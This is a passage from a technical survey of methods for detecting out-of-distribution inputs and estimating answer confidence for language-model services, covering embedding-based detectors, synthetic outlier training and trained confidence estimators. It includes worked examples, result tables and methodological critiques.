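The comparison also favours the altered copies, because Wang and colleagues used half of each dataset to find the alteration strength with the lowest ECE. An operator would need graded answers to do the same, and settings taken from another task can make calibration worse. When Wang and colleagues used RandAugment settings from the law questions on GSM8K, Gemma's ECE was 32.7, far worse than the 9.4 with plain sampling. They still recommend RandAugment for unknown tasks, which looks risky for maths because dropping or moving a number can change the right answer.

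The result for paraphrasing is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for paraphrasing and 0.7 for the other methods, so the temperature differed as well as the wording of the question. An ECE of 58 on school maths problems also suggests that something went badly wrong, perhaps because the paraphrases changed the problems. The result is therefore weak evidence against checking an answer with carefully written paraphrases.

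The study measured calibration, not OOD detection, and included no OOD texts. A perfectly calibrated score can be useless for detecting OOD text. Suppose a model answers 80% of banking questions and 80% of cooking questions correctly and always gets C = 0.8. Its ECE is 0, but C is the same for both topics, so its AUROC as an OOD score is 0.5. Conversely, a good OOD detector can fail to predict output quality. Darrin and colleagues found that one discarded translations as good as those it kept. An operator has to test 1 − C on examples of unfamiliar inputs before using it to reject them.

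### Comparing prompts with safe examples

The methods so far all depend on the target's own answers, so they share its blind spots. A second model often has different ones. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. They used this to build a classifier that also uses a second model's hidden states, but the classifier requires graded answers. Other detectors use a second model without graded answers.

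Trust the Typical, the detector by Ganguly and colleagues, needs no calls to the target because it scores only the prompt. For each of three embedding models, it compares the prompt's vector with those of safe prompts in two ways. First, it draws a ball around each safe vector, just large enough to reach that vector's k-th nearest safe neighbour, and records whether the new prompt falls inside any of these balls, and how many. Then it draws a ball around the new prompt, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts under test, and records whether this ball contains any safe vectors, and how many. A density model fitted to the resulting twelve numbers, four per embedding model, for safe prompts then produces the new prompt's OOD score.

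Suppose the reference vectors are at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and k is 1. Each reference ball then has a radius of 1. A new prompt at 2.5 falls inside one ball, and a prompt at 6 falls inside none. If the two prompts arrive together, the ball around each has a radius of 3.5, the distance between them. The ball around 2.5 contains all three reference vectors, and the ball around 6 contains none. The prompt at 2.5 therefore looks similar to the reference data on every measure.

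If the prompt at 2.5 instead arrives with one at 2.6, its ball has a radius of only 0.1 and contains no reference vectors, so two of the prompt's four numbers drop to zero. A prompt's score can therefore depend on which other prompts the detector processes with it. A detector for live traffic could avoid this problem by comparing every prompt with the same fixed batch.

The detector's results vary greatly with the kind of harmful text. Of its two versions, the one that did better on toxicity had AUROCs between 0.963 and 0.994 on six toxicity and hate-speech benchmarks. Two of these, OffensEval and Davidson, consist of tweets, while the safe examples were instructions for a chatbot, so the detector may partly have learned to tell tweets from instructions. The same version had an AUROC of only 0.580 on XSTest, whose prompts read like everyday questions. To catch 95% of the harmful prompts there,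 it would flag 87.6% of the safe ones. PolyGuard, a classifier trained on harmful examples, had an AUROC of 0.801 on the same set.

The approach is more promising for keeping a service on topic, since off-topic requests usually look different. It also needs fewer examples than the 40,000 Ganguly and colleagues used, because AUROC levelled off at around 0.9 with about 1,000. But the score contains no information about the target.

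### Reading the answer as well as the prompt

Some prompts are ambiguous until the model answers. "How can I kill a child" could be a violent request or a programmer's question about a child process (a program started by another program). An answer full of terminal commands shows that the question is about programming. *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) therefore scores the prompt and answer together.

The operator first names a category to catch, such as "impossible to answer" or "harmful or illegal". Llama 3 then writes 200 prompts that fit the category and 200 that don't, and the target answers them all. An encoder taken from Llama 3 turns each prompt and each answer into a vector, and PROOD joins the two vectors into one, Z. It fits one Gaussian to the pairs that fit the category and another to those that don't. The score for a new pair is

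Λ(Z) = log p(Z | fits) − log p(Z | doesn't fit)

If the log-density is −900 under the first Gaussian and −905 under the second, the score is 5, so the pair is about 148 times as probable under the first. PROOD updates the score after each token of the answer and stops as soon as the score crosses a threshold. If that hasn't happened after 20 tokens, it accepts the text.

PROOD keeps only the variance of each number in Z and the covariance between matching numbers in the prompt and answer vectors. A full covariance matrix has far too many entries to estimate from 200 examples, and the version that used one had an F1 of 0. F1 combines the share of a detector's flagged texts that are really OOD with the share of OOD texts it flags, and a perfect score is 1.

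Tint tested it on three benchmarks. TrustLLM's OOD prompts need tools the model doesn't have, such as access to live weather data. OR-Bench mixes toxic prompts with harmless ones that sound toxic, and AdvBench contains adversarial requests for illegal or unethical help. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over ten categories for OR-Bench. COOD is an earlier method that uses only the prompt, and GPT-4 judged the prompts directly.

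| Method | TrustLLM | OR-Bench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.805 | 0.911 | 0.784 |
| COOD | 0.943 | 0.891 | 0.871 |
| PROOD | 0.987 | 0.927 | 0.934 |

PROOD leads on all three, but OR-Bench is the fairest test because its safe and toxic prompts come from the same benchmark, and PROOD beat GPT-4 there by only 0.016. For the other two, Tint took the in-distribution prompts from a different dataset, SelfInstruct, so differences in style could have helped. On TrustLLM, the answers may also reveal the category. If a model has no live data, its answers to questions about today's weather will often mention this, and PROOD can detect that. PROOD would probably do worse with a target model that invents a forecast.

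PROOD's score therefore contains information about the target, unlike Trust the Typical's. Scoring an input takes one call, which the service has to make anyway, but preparing each category takes another 400 calls. The operator should repeat that preparation after changing the target, because the new model may refuse in different words. Tint also acknowledges that PROOD detects only the categories the operator names. A detector built for toxic and unanswerable prompts would miss, for example, a cooking question sent to a banking assistant.

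### Training a small model to imitate the target

An open model can also supply logits for a closed target's answers. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, first train the open model, or proxy, to write like the target. Their method, DisAAD, has four steps:

1. Collect 15 answers from the target to each of 100 prompts, and keep ten for each.
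2. Fine-tune a small model, Llama 3 3B, to reproduce those answers.
3. At the same time, train a second network to tell the proxy's answers from the target's, and train the proxy to fool it.
4. For each new input, get one answer from the target, run it through the proxy and record the logits at each token.

DisAAD then computes two kinds of uncertainty for each token. It takes the K largest logits, sets any negative ones to zero and calls the results α. The first uncertainty is high when there is little evidence for any token:

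EU = K / Σₖ (αₖ + 1)

The second, AU, is high when the evidence is spread over several tokens. It is the expected entropy of the token probabilities under a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over sets of probabilities) with the α values as its parameters. DisAAD multiplies the two and averages the product over the answer's least certain tokens.

Suppose two tokens each have K = 2. The first has logits of 10 and 9, so its EU is 2/21, or 0.095, and its AU is 0.67. The second has logits of 2 and 1, so its EU is 0.40 and its AU is 0.50. Softmax gives the top candidate a probability of 0.73 in both cases, but the product of EU and AU is 0.06 for the first token and 0.20 for the second, so DisAAD treats the second as less certain.

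The product can also miss the errors that matter most. With logits of 1 and 0, EU is high at 0.67, but AU is 0 because all the evidence is for one candidate. The product is therefore 0, which makes the token look perfectly reliable. Cui and colleagues describe high EU with low AU as overconfidence despite a gap in knowledge, so it might be safer to add the two numbers or report them separately.

With GPT-4 as the target, DisAAD had an AUROC of 0.808 for telling right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Semantic entropy with ten samples had 0.496. On biomedical questions, DisAAD had 0.699 and semantic entropy 0.658, and on TriviaQA they had 0.689 and 0.576. DisAAD beat semantic entropy on all three sets with a tenth of the calls per input, although its lead on the biomedical questions was small. Cui and colleagues did not test whether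 the score also detects OOD inputs.

Training the small model to imitate the target contributed little. On TruthfulQA, an unmodified Llama 3 3B that read GPT-4's answers had an AUROC of 0.778, and training it to imitate GPT-4 added only 0.030. With Llama 2 70B and Qwen3 32B as targets, the gains were 0.021 and 0.025. Most of the score therefore reflects the small model's own uncertainty rather than the target's. Half of the training prompts also came from the same dataset as the test, which an operator facing unknown inputs could not arrange. It makes sense to try an unmodified open model first and train a proxy only if that model is not accurate enough.

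### Comparing the costs

None of these studies tests all the methods on the same OOD texts, so their accuracy figures can't be used to rank the methods. The methods' resource requirements and weaknesses are easier to compare.

| Method | Calls to the target per input | Data needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | Graded answers to check it | High confidence in wrong answers to hard questions |
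| Semantic entropy | 10 to 15 | None, except to set a threshold | Misses repeated mistakes and flags open-ended questions |
| Altered inputs | 5, plus 1 for the original | Graded answers to choose the strength | Alterations that change the right answer |
| Second model: prompts only | 0 | About 1,000 acceptable prompts | Accepts harmful prompts in ordinary wording |
| Second model: prompts and answers | 1 | 400 synthetic prompts per category, with answers | Accepts anything outside the named categories |
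| Second model: trained proxy | 1 | 1,500 answers from the target | Reflects the proxy's doubts more than the target's |

An operator who wants to keep a service on topic should start by comparing prompts with acceptable examples, which measures the text directly and requires no model calls. Stated confidence and an unmodified open model are the least expensive starting points for catching wrong answers. The operator can then sample extra answers only for suspicious inputs. In a service with 100,000 requests a day, sampling nine extra answers for every request would add 900,000 calls, while sampling them for only the most unusual 5% of prompts would add 45,000. However, this arrangement never samples an ordinary-looking question that the model gets wrong.

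## Training a detector on artificial outliers

Most of the detectors described so far learn only from reference texts. A detector usually learns a better boundary if it also trains on out-of-distribution texts, but operators rarely have examples of the ones their service will receive. They can instead use artificial outliers, which are texts collected, altered or generated to stand in for the unknown ones. The wrong outliers can make a detector worse, as when training on web text made AP-OOD worse at detecting medical text.

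### Outlier exposure

Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors introduced the standard method, outlier exposure, in 2018. It trains a classifier with K classes on labelled reference texts and on a large, varied set of unrelated texts, and minimises

L = average of −log p(correct class) over reference texts + λ × average of −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ over outliers

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is smallest when the classifier gives every class a probability of 1/K, so it pushes predictions on outliers towards uniform. With four classes, a prediction of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 on an outlier gives a loss of 3.46, while a uniform prediction gives 1.39. The weight λ sets how much the outliers count. After training, the OOD score is 1 minus the highest class probability, as in Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline. The training is meant to make the classifier's predictions less confident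 on outliers that were not in the training data, too.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (Hu and Khan, 2021) tested this with BERT, using Wikipedia sentences as the outliers. Averaged over five OOD datasets, AUROC rose from 0.918 to 0.986 for a classifier of newsgroup posts and from 0.635 to 0.953 for a classifier of short questions. For a classifier trained on SST film reviews, it rose from 0.756 to 0.867, the lowest final score of the three. One of that classifier's OOD datasets was IMDB, which also consists of film reviews, and training on Wikipedia sentences probably does little to help a classifier tell two sets of film reviews apart. In much of the later work, researchers try to make outliers closer to the reference texts.

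### Altering and splicing existing text

Around 2021, before it was common to generate outliers with a language model, researchers mostly made them from text they already had. In *NoiER*, Jang and Lukasiewicz make noisy copies of each training batch of reference texts by deleting words at random, shuffling them or replacing them with random words. The classifier learns to predict the correct labels for the originals and to give equal probability to every label for the copies. A noisy copy still looks somewhat like a reference text, so training on it should teach the classifier not to rely on superficial patterns. Some of the original sentence has to survive, though, because Hu and Khan found that sentences made entirely of random words did not help.

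Training with all three kinds of noise raised the AUROC of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, from 0.770 to 0.821 on news headlines, from 0.599 to 0.766 on real and fake news titles, and from 0.416 to 0.889 on tweets about COVID-19. Classification accuracy fell by about 1%. Choosing the best noise for each dataset raised the three AUROCs to 0.929, 0.802 and 0.926. However, Jang and Lukasiewicz made that choice with a measure that requires OOD texts, so an operator who has none should expect the lower figures.

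The best kind of noise differed between datasets, and text length may be the reason. In validation tests with tweets as the reference set, deletion alone gave an AUROC of 0.950 and replacement alone gave 0.706. With news headlines as the reference set, deletion gave 0.646 and replacement gave 0.936. The tweets averaged 42 tokens, and the headlines and titles used as OOD text averaged 10 to 17. Deleting 40% of a tweet's words brings it closer to the length of a headline, so the classifier may have learned that short texts are OOD. That rule would fail when headlines are the reference set and tweets are OOD, because the OOD texts are then the longer ones.

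Chen and Yu, in *GOLD*, start from a few real OOD examples. Their detector is for task-oriented chatbots, and its seed set is 1% of the size of the in-distribution training set. The recipe has four steps:

1. For each seed conversation, find 24 utterances in another source, such as questions from Quora, that resemble what the user said. For "Do you know if it will rain on Friday?", one match is "Will it rain that day?"
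2. Put each match in place of a random user utterance in the seed conversation.
3. Run three existing detectors on the new conversation and keep it if at least two call it OOD.
4. Train a classifier to separate the in-distribution conversations from the seeds and the conversations that passed the vote.

On STAR, a set of conversations about everyday tasks, GOLD had an AUROC of 0.868. Mahalanobis distance, the best method that did not train on outliers, had 0.800. A classifier trained on all 1,248 real OOD examples had 0.987, far better than GOLD, which used about 220 real examples plus artificial ones.

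Chen and Yu then changed one part of the recipe at a time. Without the vote, GOLD's result on STAR fell from 0.389 to 0.249, because some of the Quora questions overlapped with topics the chatbot could handle. Using half as many seeds and twice as many matches reduced it to 0.198, although the number of artificial outliers stayed the same. Using medical questions, which are very far from the chatbot's topics, gave 0.272. Chen and Yu label these figures AUROC, but the values are so low that they are probably areas under the precision–recall curve, another ranking measure, which is lower when OOD texts are rare. The method of choosing matches made much less difference. Random matches gave an AUROC of 0.853, against 0.868 for the best method.

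### Steering a generator towards the boundary

*PnPOOD* (Rawat, Hebbalaguppe and Vig, 2021) was an early method that used a language model to write outliers. It gives the model the first two words of a reference text and steers it towards a list of words from another domain. For example, one post about computers began "This article includes answers". Given "This article" and steered by science words such as "climate" and "earth", the model wrote a sentence about a study of global warming.

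Some artificial outliers end up far from the reference texts. Rawat and colleagues therefore turn each outlier into a vector with BERT, measure its distance from the centre of the reference texts, and keep only those near the edge of the reference cluster. They then train the classifier on these outliers with the outlier exposure loss.

The experiments used six pairs of newsgroup topics, such as computers as the reference set and sports as OOD. The average AUROC was 0.64 without outliers, 0.87 with real posts about science and religion as outliers, and 0.90 with generated ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from having any outliers at all, whether real or generated.

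### Making outliers without writing any text

A detector works with vectors, so artificial outliers don't have to be readable text. Hu and Khan take the embedding of a training text and push it in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss, far enough to leave the region where real texts lie. They combine these perturbed embeddings with the Wikipedia sentences.

They also replace the uniform target. Their classifier outputs an amount of evidence for each class, and its OOD score is the vacuity, which measures how little evidence there is:

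vacuity = K / (K + total evidence)

Suppose a sentiment classifier has two classes. A mixed review with 49 units of evidence for each class has a vacuity of 2/100, or 0.02, and a text with no evidence for either has a vacuity of 1. Both texts get a probability of 0.5 for each class, so their softmax scores would be the same. Training lowers vacuity on reference texts and raises it on outliers. The table gives the average AUROC over the same five OOD datasets.

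| Outliers in training | Newsgroup posts | Short questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.689 | 0.683 | 0.690 |
| Wikipedia sentences | 0.991 | 0.995 | 0.878 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 0.953 | 0.827 | 0.895 |
| Both | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.919 |

The perturbed embeddings help most when the OOD text is similar to the reference set. With SST as the reference set and IMDB as OOD, a detector trained on them had an AUROC of 0.959, compared with 0.795 for one trained on Wikipedia sentences and 0.977 for one trained on both. The direction of the perturbation seems to matter. When Jang and Lukasiewicz instead added random noise to DistilBERT's sentence vectors, AUROC fell on all three of their datasets.

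*DROID* (2025) makes outliers by mixing the vectors of two requests with different known intents:

h = θh₁ + (1 − θ)h₂

The weight θ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the vectors are (4, 0) and (0, 2) and θ is 0.5, the outlier is (2, 1), halfway between them. These mixtures fill the gaps between known intents, where unknown intents from the same domain tend to fall after fine-tuning. But a mixture always lies between two known intents, so it can't represent a recipe sent to a banking assistant. *DROID* therefore also uses text from other domains as outliers. About 500 outliers of each kind per pass through the data gave the most stable results.

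Another way to make OOD examples is to change the list of allowed labels. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) uses Llama 3.1 8B to decide which of three possible intents fits a request, if any. Examples where none fits combine an ordinary request with three random intents that exclude the right one. "What's my balance?" might appear with "order a card", "report fraud" and "change my PIN". In use, a classifier supplies the three most likely intents, so real OOD requests are probably harder to recognise than these examples.

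### Asking a language model for outliers

Operators can now prompt a language model to write the outliers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) uses Llama 3 70B Instruct, with a different procedure for each kind of OOD text.

A single prompt is enough to generate near-OOD text. It contains several reference texts as examples of style and an instruction to write five texts of a new kind. For instance, one prompt contains public comments labelled positive or negative and an instruction to write five film reviews with matching labels.

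For far-OOD text, the reference texts would be poor examples, so Abbas and colleagues generate it in two stages. They first ask the model for ten maths questions without answers. To make the results more varied, they then put five such questions into a second prompt and ask for five new questions with worked answers. In both cases, they remove texts that are invalid, repetitive, low-quality, very long or very short.

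They train two kinds of detector on the results. The first adds a small binary classifier, or head, to a model whose weights stay fixed. If φ(x) is the model's final hidden state for text x, the head learns a weight vector w and computes

z = wᵀφ(x), p(OOD) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

With φ(x) = (2, 1) and w = (1, −0.5), z is 1.5 and the probability of OOD is 0.82. Training changes only w, so the model's predictions stay the same. The operator needs some reference texts, but they don't have to come from the model's training data.

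Abbas and colleagues used this head on Starling-RM-7B-alpha, a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training. The model picked the better answer in 98% of chat comparisons but only 58% of reasoning comparisons, so a developer would want to ignore its scores on reasoning. The head distinguished chat from reasoning with 94.8% accuracy after training on generated outliers and 95.2% after training on real ones.

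The second kind of detector is a classifier with K + 1 classes, where the extra class means OOD. Training updates the model itself, so it learns the original task and OOD detection together. This may improve both, but it can also hurt performance on the original task.

### How well generated outliers work

Abbas and colleagues tested the K + 1 version with Llama 2 13B on two tasks. One classifies reader comments from Civil Comments as toxic or not. The other judges answers to prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, with non-violent unethical behaviour as the reference category. The far-OOD sets are MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, and GSM8K. The near-OOD sets for comments are SST-2 film reviews and ToxiGen, which contains toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. The near-OOD sets for BeaverTails are its other categories of harm. The table gives FPR95.

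| Reference set | OOD texts | Energy score | Generated outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | GSM8K | 96.36% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Civil Comments | MBPP | 80.80% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Civil Comments | SST-2 | 70.35% | 10.16% | 0.06% |
| Civil Comments | ToxiGen | 84.89% | 12.66% | 4.79% |
| BeaverTails | GSM8K | 47.38% | 0.00% | 0.23% |
| BeaverTails | MBPP | 34.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
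| BeaverTails | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 92.50% | 55.78% | 22.00% |
| BeaverTails | Discrimination and hate speech | 92.94% | 66.38% | 50.56% |

The far-OOD results are perfect, but maths and code are easy to tell apart from reader comments. The energy score is also a weak baseline here, and Abbas and colleagues did not test the hidden-state distances that Uppaal and colleagues found very effective for detecting changes of domain. An operator should try one of these distances before generating outliers.

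On near-OOD text, training on generated outliers clearly worked better than using the energy score, but on both BeaverTails splits the detector still accepted more than half of the OOD texts as in-distribution. On the first split, accuracy on the original task also fell from 83.54% to 68.91%. It fell to 73.52% when the detector was trained on real outliers, so much of the drop seems to come from adding a class that closely resembles the existing ones.

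A separate detector avoids this loss. Abbas and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of the model solely to detect OOD text and kept the original classifier for the toxicity labels. Accuracy on Civil Comments stayed at 92.04%, compared with 89.26% for the three-class model trained for ToxiGen. FPR95 was 14.47% on ToxiGen, slightly worse than with three classes, and 8.13% on SST-2, slightly better. They did not report results for this version on the BeaverTails splits, where it would have been most useful.

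The three-class model failed to put 145 ToxiGen texts in the OOD class, but 111 of these misses did little harm because the model still labelled the texts correctly as toxic or harmless. The more worrying mistakes are the 25 toxic texts it labelled harmless.

Detection was somewhat worse on two datasets when a smaller model generated the outliers. With Llama 3 8B instead of 70B, FPR95 rose from 10.16% to 13.62% on SST-2 and from 12.66% to 18.82% on ToxiGen, but remained at 0% on GSM8K.

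### Do the prompts give away the test?

Rawat and colleagues warned in 2021 that results can be misleading when the training outliers come from the same domains as the OOD test texts. Abbas and colleagues use no real OOD texts in training, but their prompts describe the test sets closely.

For the test on GSM8K, they ask for maths problems that contain numbers and a person's name or another subject. They also ask for each answer to end with four hash signs and the final number, as in GSM8K. In the BeaverTails tests, the classifier receives the answer as well as the question, so it could recognise GSM8K by the hash signs alone. For MBPP, they ask for problems that suit entry-level programmers and cover programming fundamentals and the standard library. The paper describes MBPP in almost the same words.

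The near-OOD prompts are just as specific. The SST-2 prompt specifies film reviews, and the ToxiGen prompt specifies implicitly toxic statements about minority groups, without slurs or swearing. This implicit toxicity distinguishes ToxiGen from older toxicity datasets. Each BeaverTails prompt names the harm category being tested and lists typical topics from it.

Another problem with ToxiGen is that a language model wrote its statements. The detector was trained to separate reader comments written by people from outliers written by Llama, so it could have done well on ToxiGen partly by recognising machine-written text. This can't explain the results on SST-2, where people wrote the test reviews.

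So the objection is largely right. The experiments show that an operator who can describe a kind of OOD text doesn't need to collect examples of it. This is useful because writing a prompt is much easier than gathering thousands of texts. But the experiments provide little evidence about detecting texts that nobody thought to describe, which are the main reason for having an OOD detector.

Abbas and colleagues ran one test on a kind of outlier missing from training. A model trained on outliers imitating ToxiGen and GSM8K rejected all the MBPP texts. This is encouraging, but it only shows that learning to reject maths helps a detector reject code, when both are very different from reader comments. A harder test would have been to train on generated film reviews and test on ToxiGen, or to leave one of the BeaverTails categories out of training.

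### Which detectors work in front of a closed model

Outlier exposure, NoiER, PnPOOD, Hu and Khan's method and the K + 1 classifier all change the weights of the classifier they protect, so they suit operators who train their own. The binary head on fixed features needs only the classifier's hidden states, so it also suits a downloaded model that the operator doesn't want to change.

None of these is possible with a model behind an API. The operator can instead train a small open model to separate reference texts from outliers and place it in front of the closed one. GOLD and the separate detector from Abbas and colleagues work this way. The operator can train such a classifier on any outlier text, and also on perturbed or mixed embeddings, because the small model's vectors are accessible.

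A classifier trained on artificial outliers, like other detectors that read only the prompt, receives no information about the target model. It will therefore keep rejecting the same texts after the operator switches to a stronger model.

### A procedure for building and testing the outliers

The experiments suggest that an operator building a detector, for example for a banking assistant, should train it on outliers from several sources and test it on kinds of outliers that were not in its training data.

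1. **Generate several kinds of outlier.** The operator could use banking requests with words replaced, real questions from a public forum, generated requests about cooking and travel, and generated questions about insurance and tax. The last kind is the most useful because it lies close to banking. A language model should also write some ordinary banking requests for the reference set, so that the detector can't treat machine-written style as a sign of OOD text.

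2. **Look for outliers that are really in-distribution.** A prompt for insurance questions might produce "How do I cancel the travel cover on my credit card?", which the assistant should answer. If it stays among the outliers, it teaches the detector to reject real customers. The operator can find such cases by sorting the outliers by distance to the nearest reference text and reading the closest ones. A vote between existing detectors, as in GOLD, is quicker, but it also discards genuine outliers that those detectors miss, and the new detector needs those most.

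3. **Hold out whole kinds.** The operator trains on three of the four kinds, measures FPR95 on the fourth, and repeats this until each kind has been the test. Suppose the detector accepts 8% of insurance and tax questions when it has trained on others like them, and 60% when it has not. The 60% is a better guide to how it will treat a kind of request that nobody anticipated. A random split would hide this, because every kind would appear in both training and validation. It also helps to generate the held-out kind with a different language model, since texts from one model may share a style.

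4. **Choose settings by the held-out results.** These include the weight λ, the number of outliers and the kinds of noise. More outliers don't always help. In GOLD, the benefit levelled off at about 24 per seed. An average over kinds can hide a failure on one of them, so the operator should look at the worst result too.

5. **Train the final detector on every kind.** The operator should add any real OOD requests from the service's logs, even if there are only a few hundred. In GOLD, extra artificial variants did not make up for having fewer real examples.

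## Training a confidence estimator on graded answers

An operator can also grade the target model's answers to a set of questions and train a small classifier, called a confidence estimator, to predict whether an answer is right. The estimator learns which answers tend to be wrong, including wrong answers to familiar questions, whereas a detector trained on artificial outliers learns which inputs look foreign. The estimator outputs the probability that an answer is right, so an operator can use 1 minus that probability as a risk score. In this section, AUROC is the chance that the estimator gives a random right answer more confidence than a random wrong one.

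### From graded answers to a classifier

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers.
2. Have the target answer each question, and grade each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Describe each answer with a list of numbers, called features, such as the average entropy of its tokens.
4. Fit a classifier that predicts the grade from the features, and test it on questions it has not seen.

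Automatic grading introduces errors that the classifier learns. In the two main studies in this section, a short answer counts as right if its word overlap with the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least about 0.3. If the reference is "the 1920s" and the model writes "the 1930s", half the words match, so the wrong answer is marked right. An operator should read a sample of the grades before fitting the classifier.

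A single grade per question can also be a poor training target for an estimator that predicts errors from the question alone, before the model answers, because the model may get a question right once and wrong on most other attempts. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026) therefore samples ten answers per question and trains the estimator on the share that are wrong. On SQuAD, a set of questions about supplied passages, this raised AUROC from 0.732 to 0.780 for Gemma-4-E2B but only from 0.852 to 0.857 for Qwen3.5-9B. Estimators that also read the answer did not improve consistently, which makes sense because they have to judge one particular answer.

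### What each level of access adds

Liu, Pan and colleagues built the same estimator for three levels of access. All three versions use a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

The grey-box version uses 20 features, ten for the answer and ten for the question. Each set contains the maximum, minimum, average and standard deviation of the token entropies, the same four statistics for the negative log-probabilities, and the average and standard deviation of the probabilities.

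The white-box version adds two hidden states from the model's middle layer, one at the last token of the question and one at the last token of the answer. For Llama 2 7B, this brings the total to 8,212 features, too many for a few thousand graded answers, so Liu, Pan and colleagues keep the 20 grey-box features and only the 300 hidden-state values most closely related to the grades. The middle layer generally worked better than the last one, possibly because the last layer is more specialized for predicting the next token.

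The black-box version takes the same features from an open "tool LLM". The tool was Gemma 7B for answers from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and Llama 2 7B for answers from Gemma 7B.

The table shows AUROCs averaged over the three targets. CoQA has questions about a supplied passage, and WMT14 here is French-to-English translation. The third row uses whichever single entropy or probability score did best for each model and dataset.

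| Estimator | TriviaQA | CoQA | WMT14 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.535 | 0.537 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.784 | 0.633 | 0.532 | – |
| Best single probability score | 0.829 | 0.681 | 0.751 | 0.744 |
| Trained, grey-box | 0.846 | 0.714 | 0.759 | 0.756 |
| Trained, white-box | 0.884 | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.794 |
| Trained, black-box | 0.882 | 0.777 | 0.785 | 0.754 |

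Training on probabilities alone improved on the best single score by 0.01 to 0.03. This slightly understates the value of training, because an operator wouldn't know in advance which single score would be best. Adding hidden states improved the result by a further 0.03 to 0.07.

The black-box version nearly matched the white-box one, but its performance depended on which model read the answers. On TriviaQA, using Gemma to read Llama 2's answers gave an AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.897 from Llama 2's own hidden states. On MMLU, using Llama 2 to read Gemma's answers gave only 0.765, compared with 0.833 from Gemma's own hidden states. An operator with a closed frontier target will usually have to use a weaker model to read its answers, as in the MMLU case, because the strongest open models are some months behind.

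The white-box estimator ranked answers better, but it was not better calibrated overall. Liu, Pan and colleagues recalibrated every score and measured ECE on the three tasks other than MMLU. The white-box estimator had a lower ECE than the best untrained score in only one of the nine combinations of model and task. For Llama 3 8B on CoQA, its ECE was 0.122, compared with 0.031 for average token probability. An operator who wants to tell users that an answer is "70% likely to be right" therefore has to check calibration separately from AUROC.

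### Features from altered prompts

With output-only access and no second model to read hidden states from, the features can come from how the answers vary. Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, use six ways of provoking variation:

- Stochastic decoding sends the same prompt five times with different ways of choosing tokens.
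- Paraphrasing applies back-translation to the supplied passage, or to the question if there is none.
- Sentence permutation reorders up to five sentences that contain names.
- Entity frequency amplification repeats one such sentence three times.
- Stopword removal deletes common words such as "the" but keeps negations.
- Split response consistency cuts a longer answer in two and checks whether the parts contradict each other.

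Each of the first five yields two features: the number of distinct meanings among the answers and their average word overlap. The last yields one, the highest probability of a contradiction. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the 11 features into a probability. Suppose the sum used only two features and were 1 − 0.8 × (distinct meanings) + 2 × (overlap). Five identical answers have one meaning and an overlap of 1, so the sum is 2.2 and the confidence is 0.90. Answers with two meanings and an overlap of 0.5 give a sum of 0.4 and a confidence of 0.60.

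Pedapati and colleagues trained this estimator on 1,000 graded questions from the dataset they tested it on. The table compares it with the best of seven untrained scores, which include semantic entropy and the average of five stated confidences.

| Dataset | Llama 2 13B, best untrained | Llama 2 13B, trained | GPT-4, best untrained | GPT-4, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
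| SQuAD | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| CoQA | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Natural Questions | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Giving the untrained scores as many queries as the trained estimator barely changed them. The trained estimator's advantage was much smaller for GPT-4, where the best untrained score was always average stated confidence. Stated confidence is therefore the better method to try first for a strong model, since it takes five calls, while the trained estimator takes 25, or 15 with a loss of up to 0.03 in AUROC.

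The method did poorly on summaries by BART, an older summariser, with an AUROC of 0.57 on both news datasets. Word overlap among the summaries did slightly better on its own. When a task has many good answers, variation among the answers is weak evidence of an error.

On SQuAD with Flan-UL2, an open Google model, the only feature with a meaningful fitted weight was the word overlap among answers to reordered passages. A logistic regression with one feature ranks answers exactly as that feature does, so the overlap alone would give about the same AUROC of 0.80. Measuring the same overlap on repeated samples of the unaltered prompt gave an AUROC of 0.70. The gain therefore came from reordering the passage, and training mainly identified reordering as the useful alteration.

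An estimator trained on one model's answers also worked on another's. On TriviaQA, an estimator trained on Llama 2's answers had an AUROC of 0.94 on GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.96 for one trained on GPT-4's own. The largest drop in AUROC on the question-answering datasets was 0.08. An operator who switches models could probably keep using such an estimator for a while, but one trained on the old model's hidden states would need refitting because the new model's vectors have different meanings.

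### Newer estimators

In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) ask the model roughly 50 yes-or-no questions after it answers, such as "Are you able to explain your answer?" A linear classifier then uses the probabilities of "yes" to predict whether the answer is correct. On GPT-4o mini's answers to GSM8K, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.732, compared with 0.555 for semantic entropy and 0.547 for a single question about confidence. If the API hides probabilities, the operator can estimate them by sampling, but ten samples of each question would take about 500 short calls per answer.

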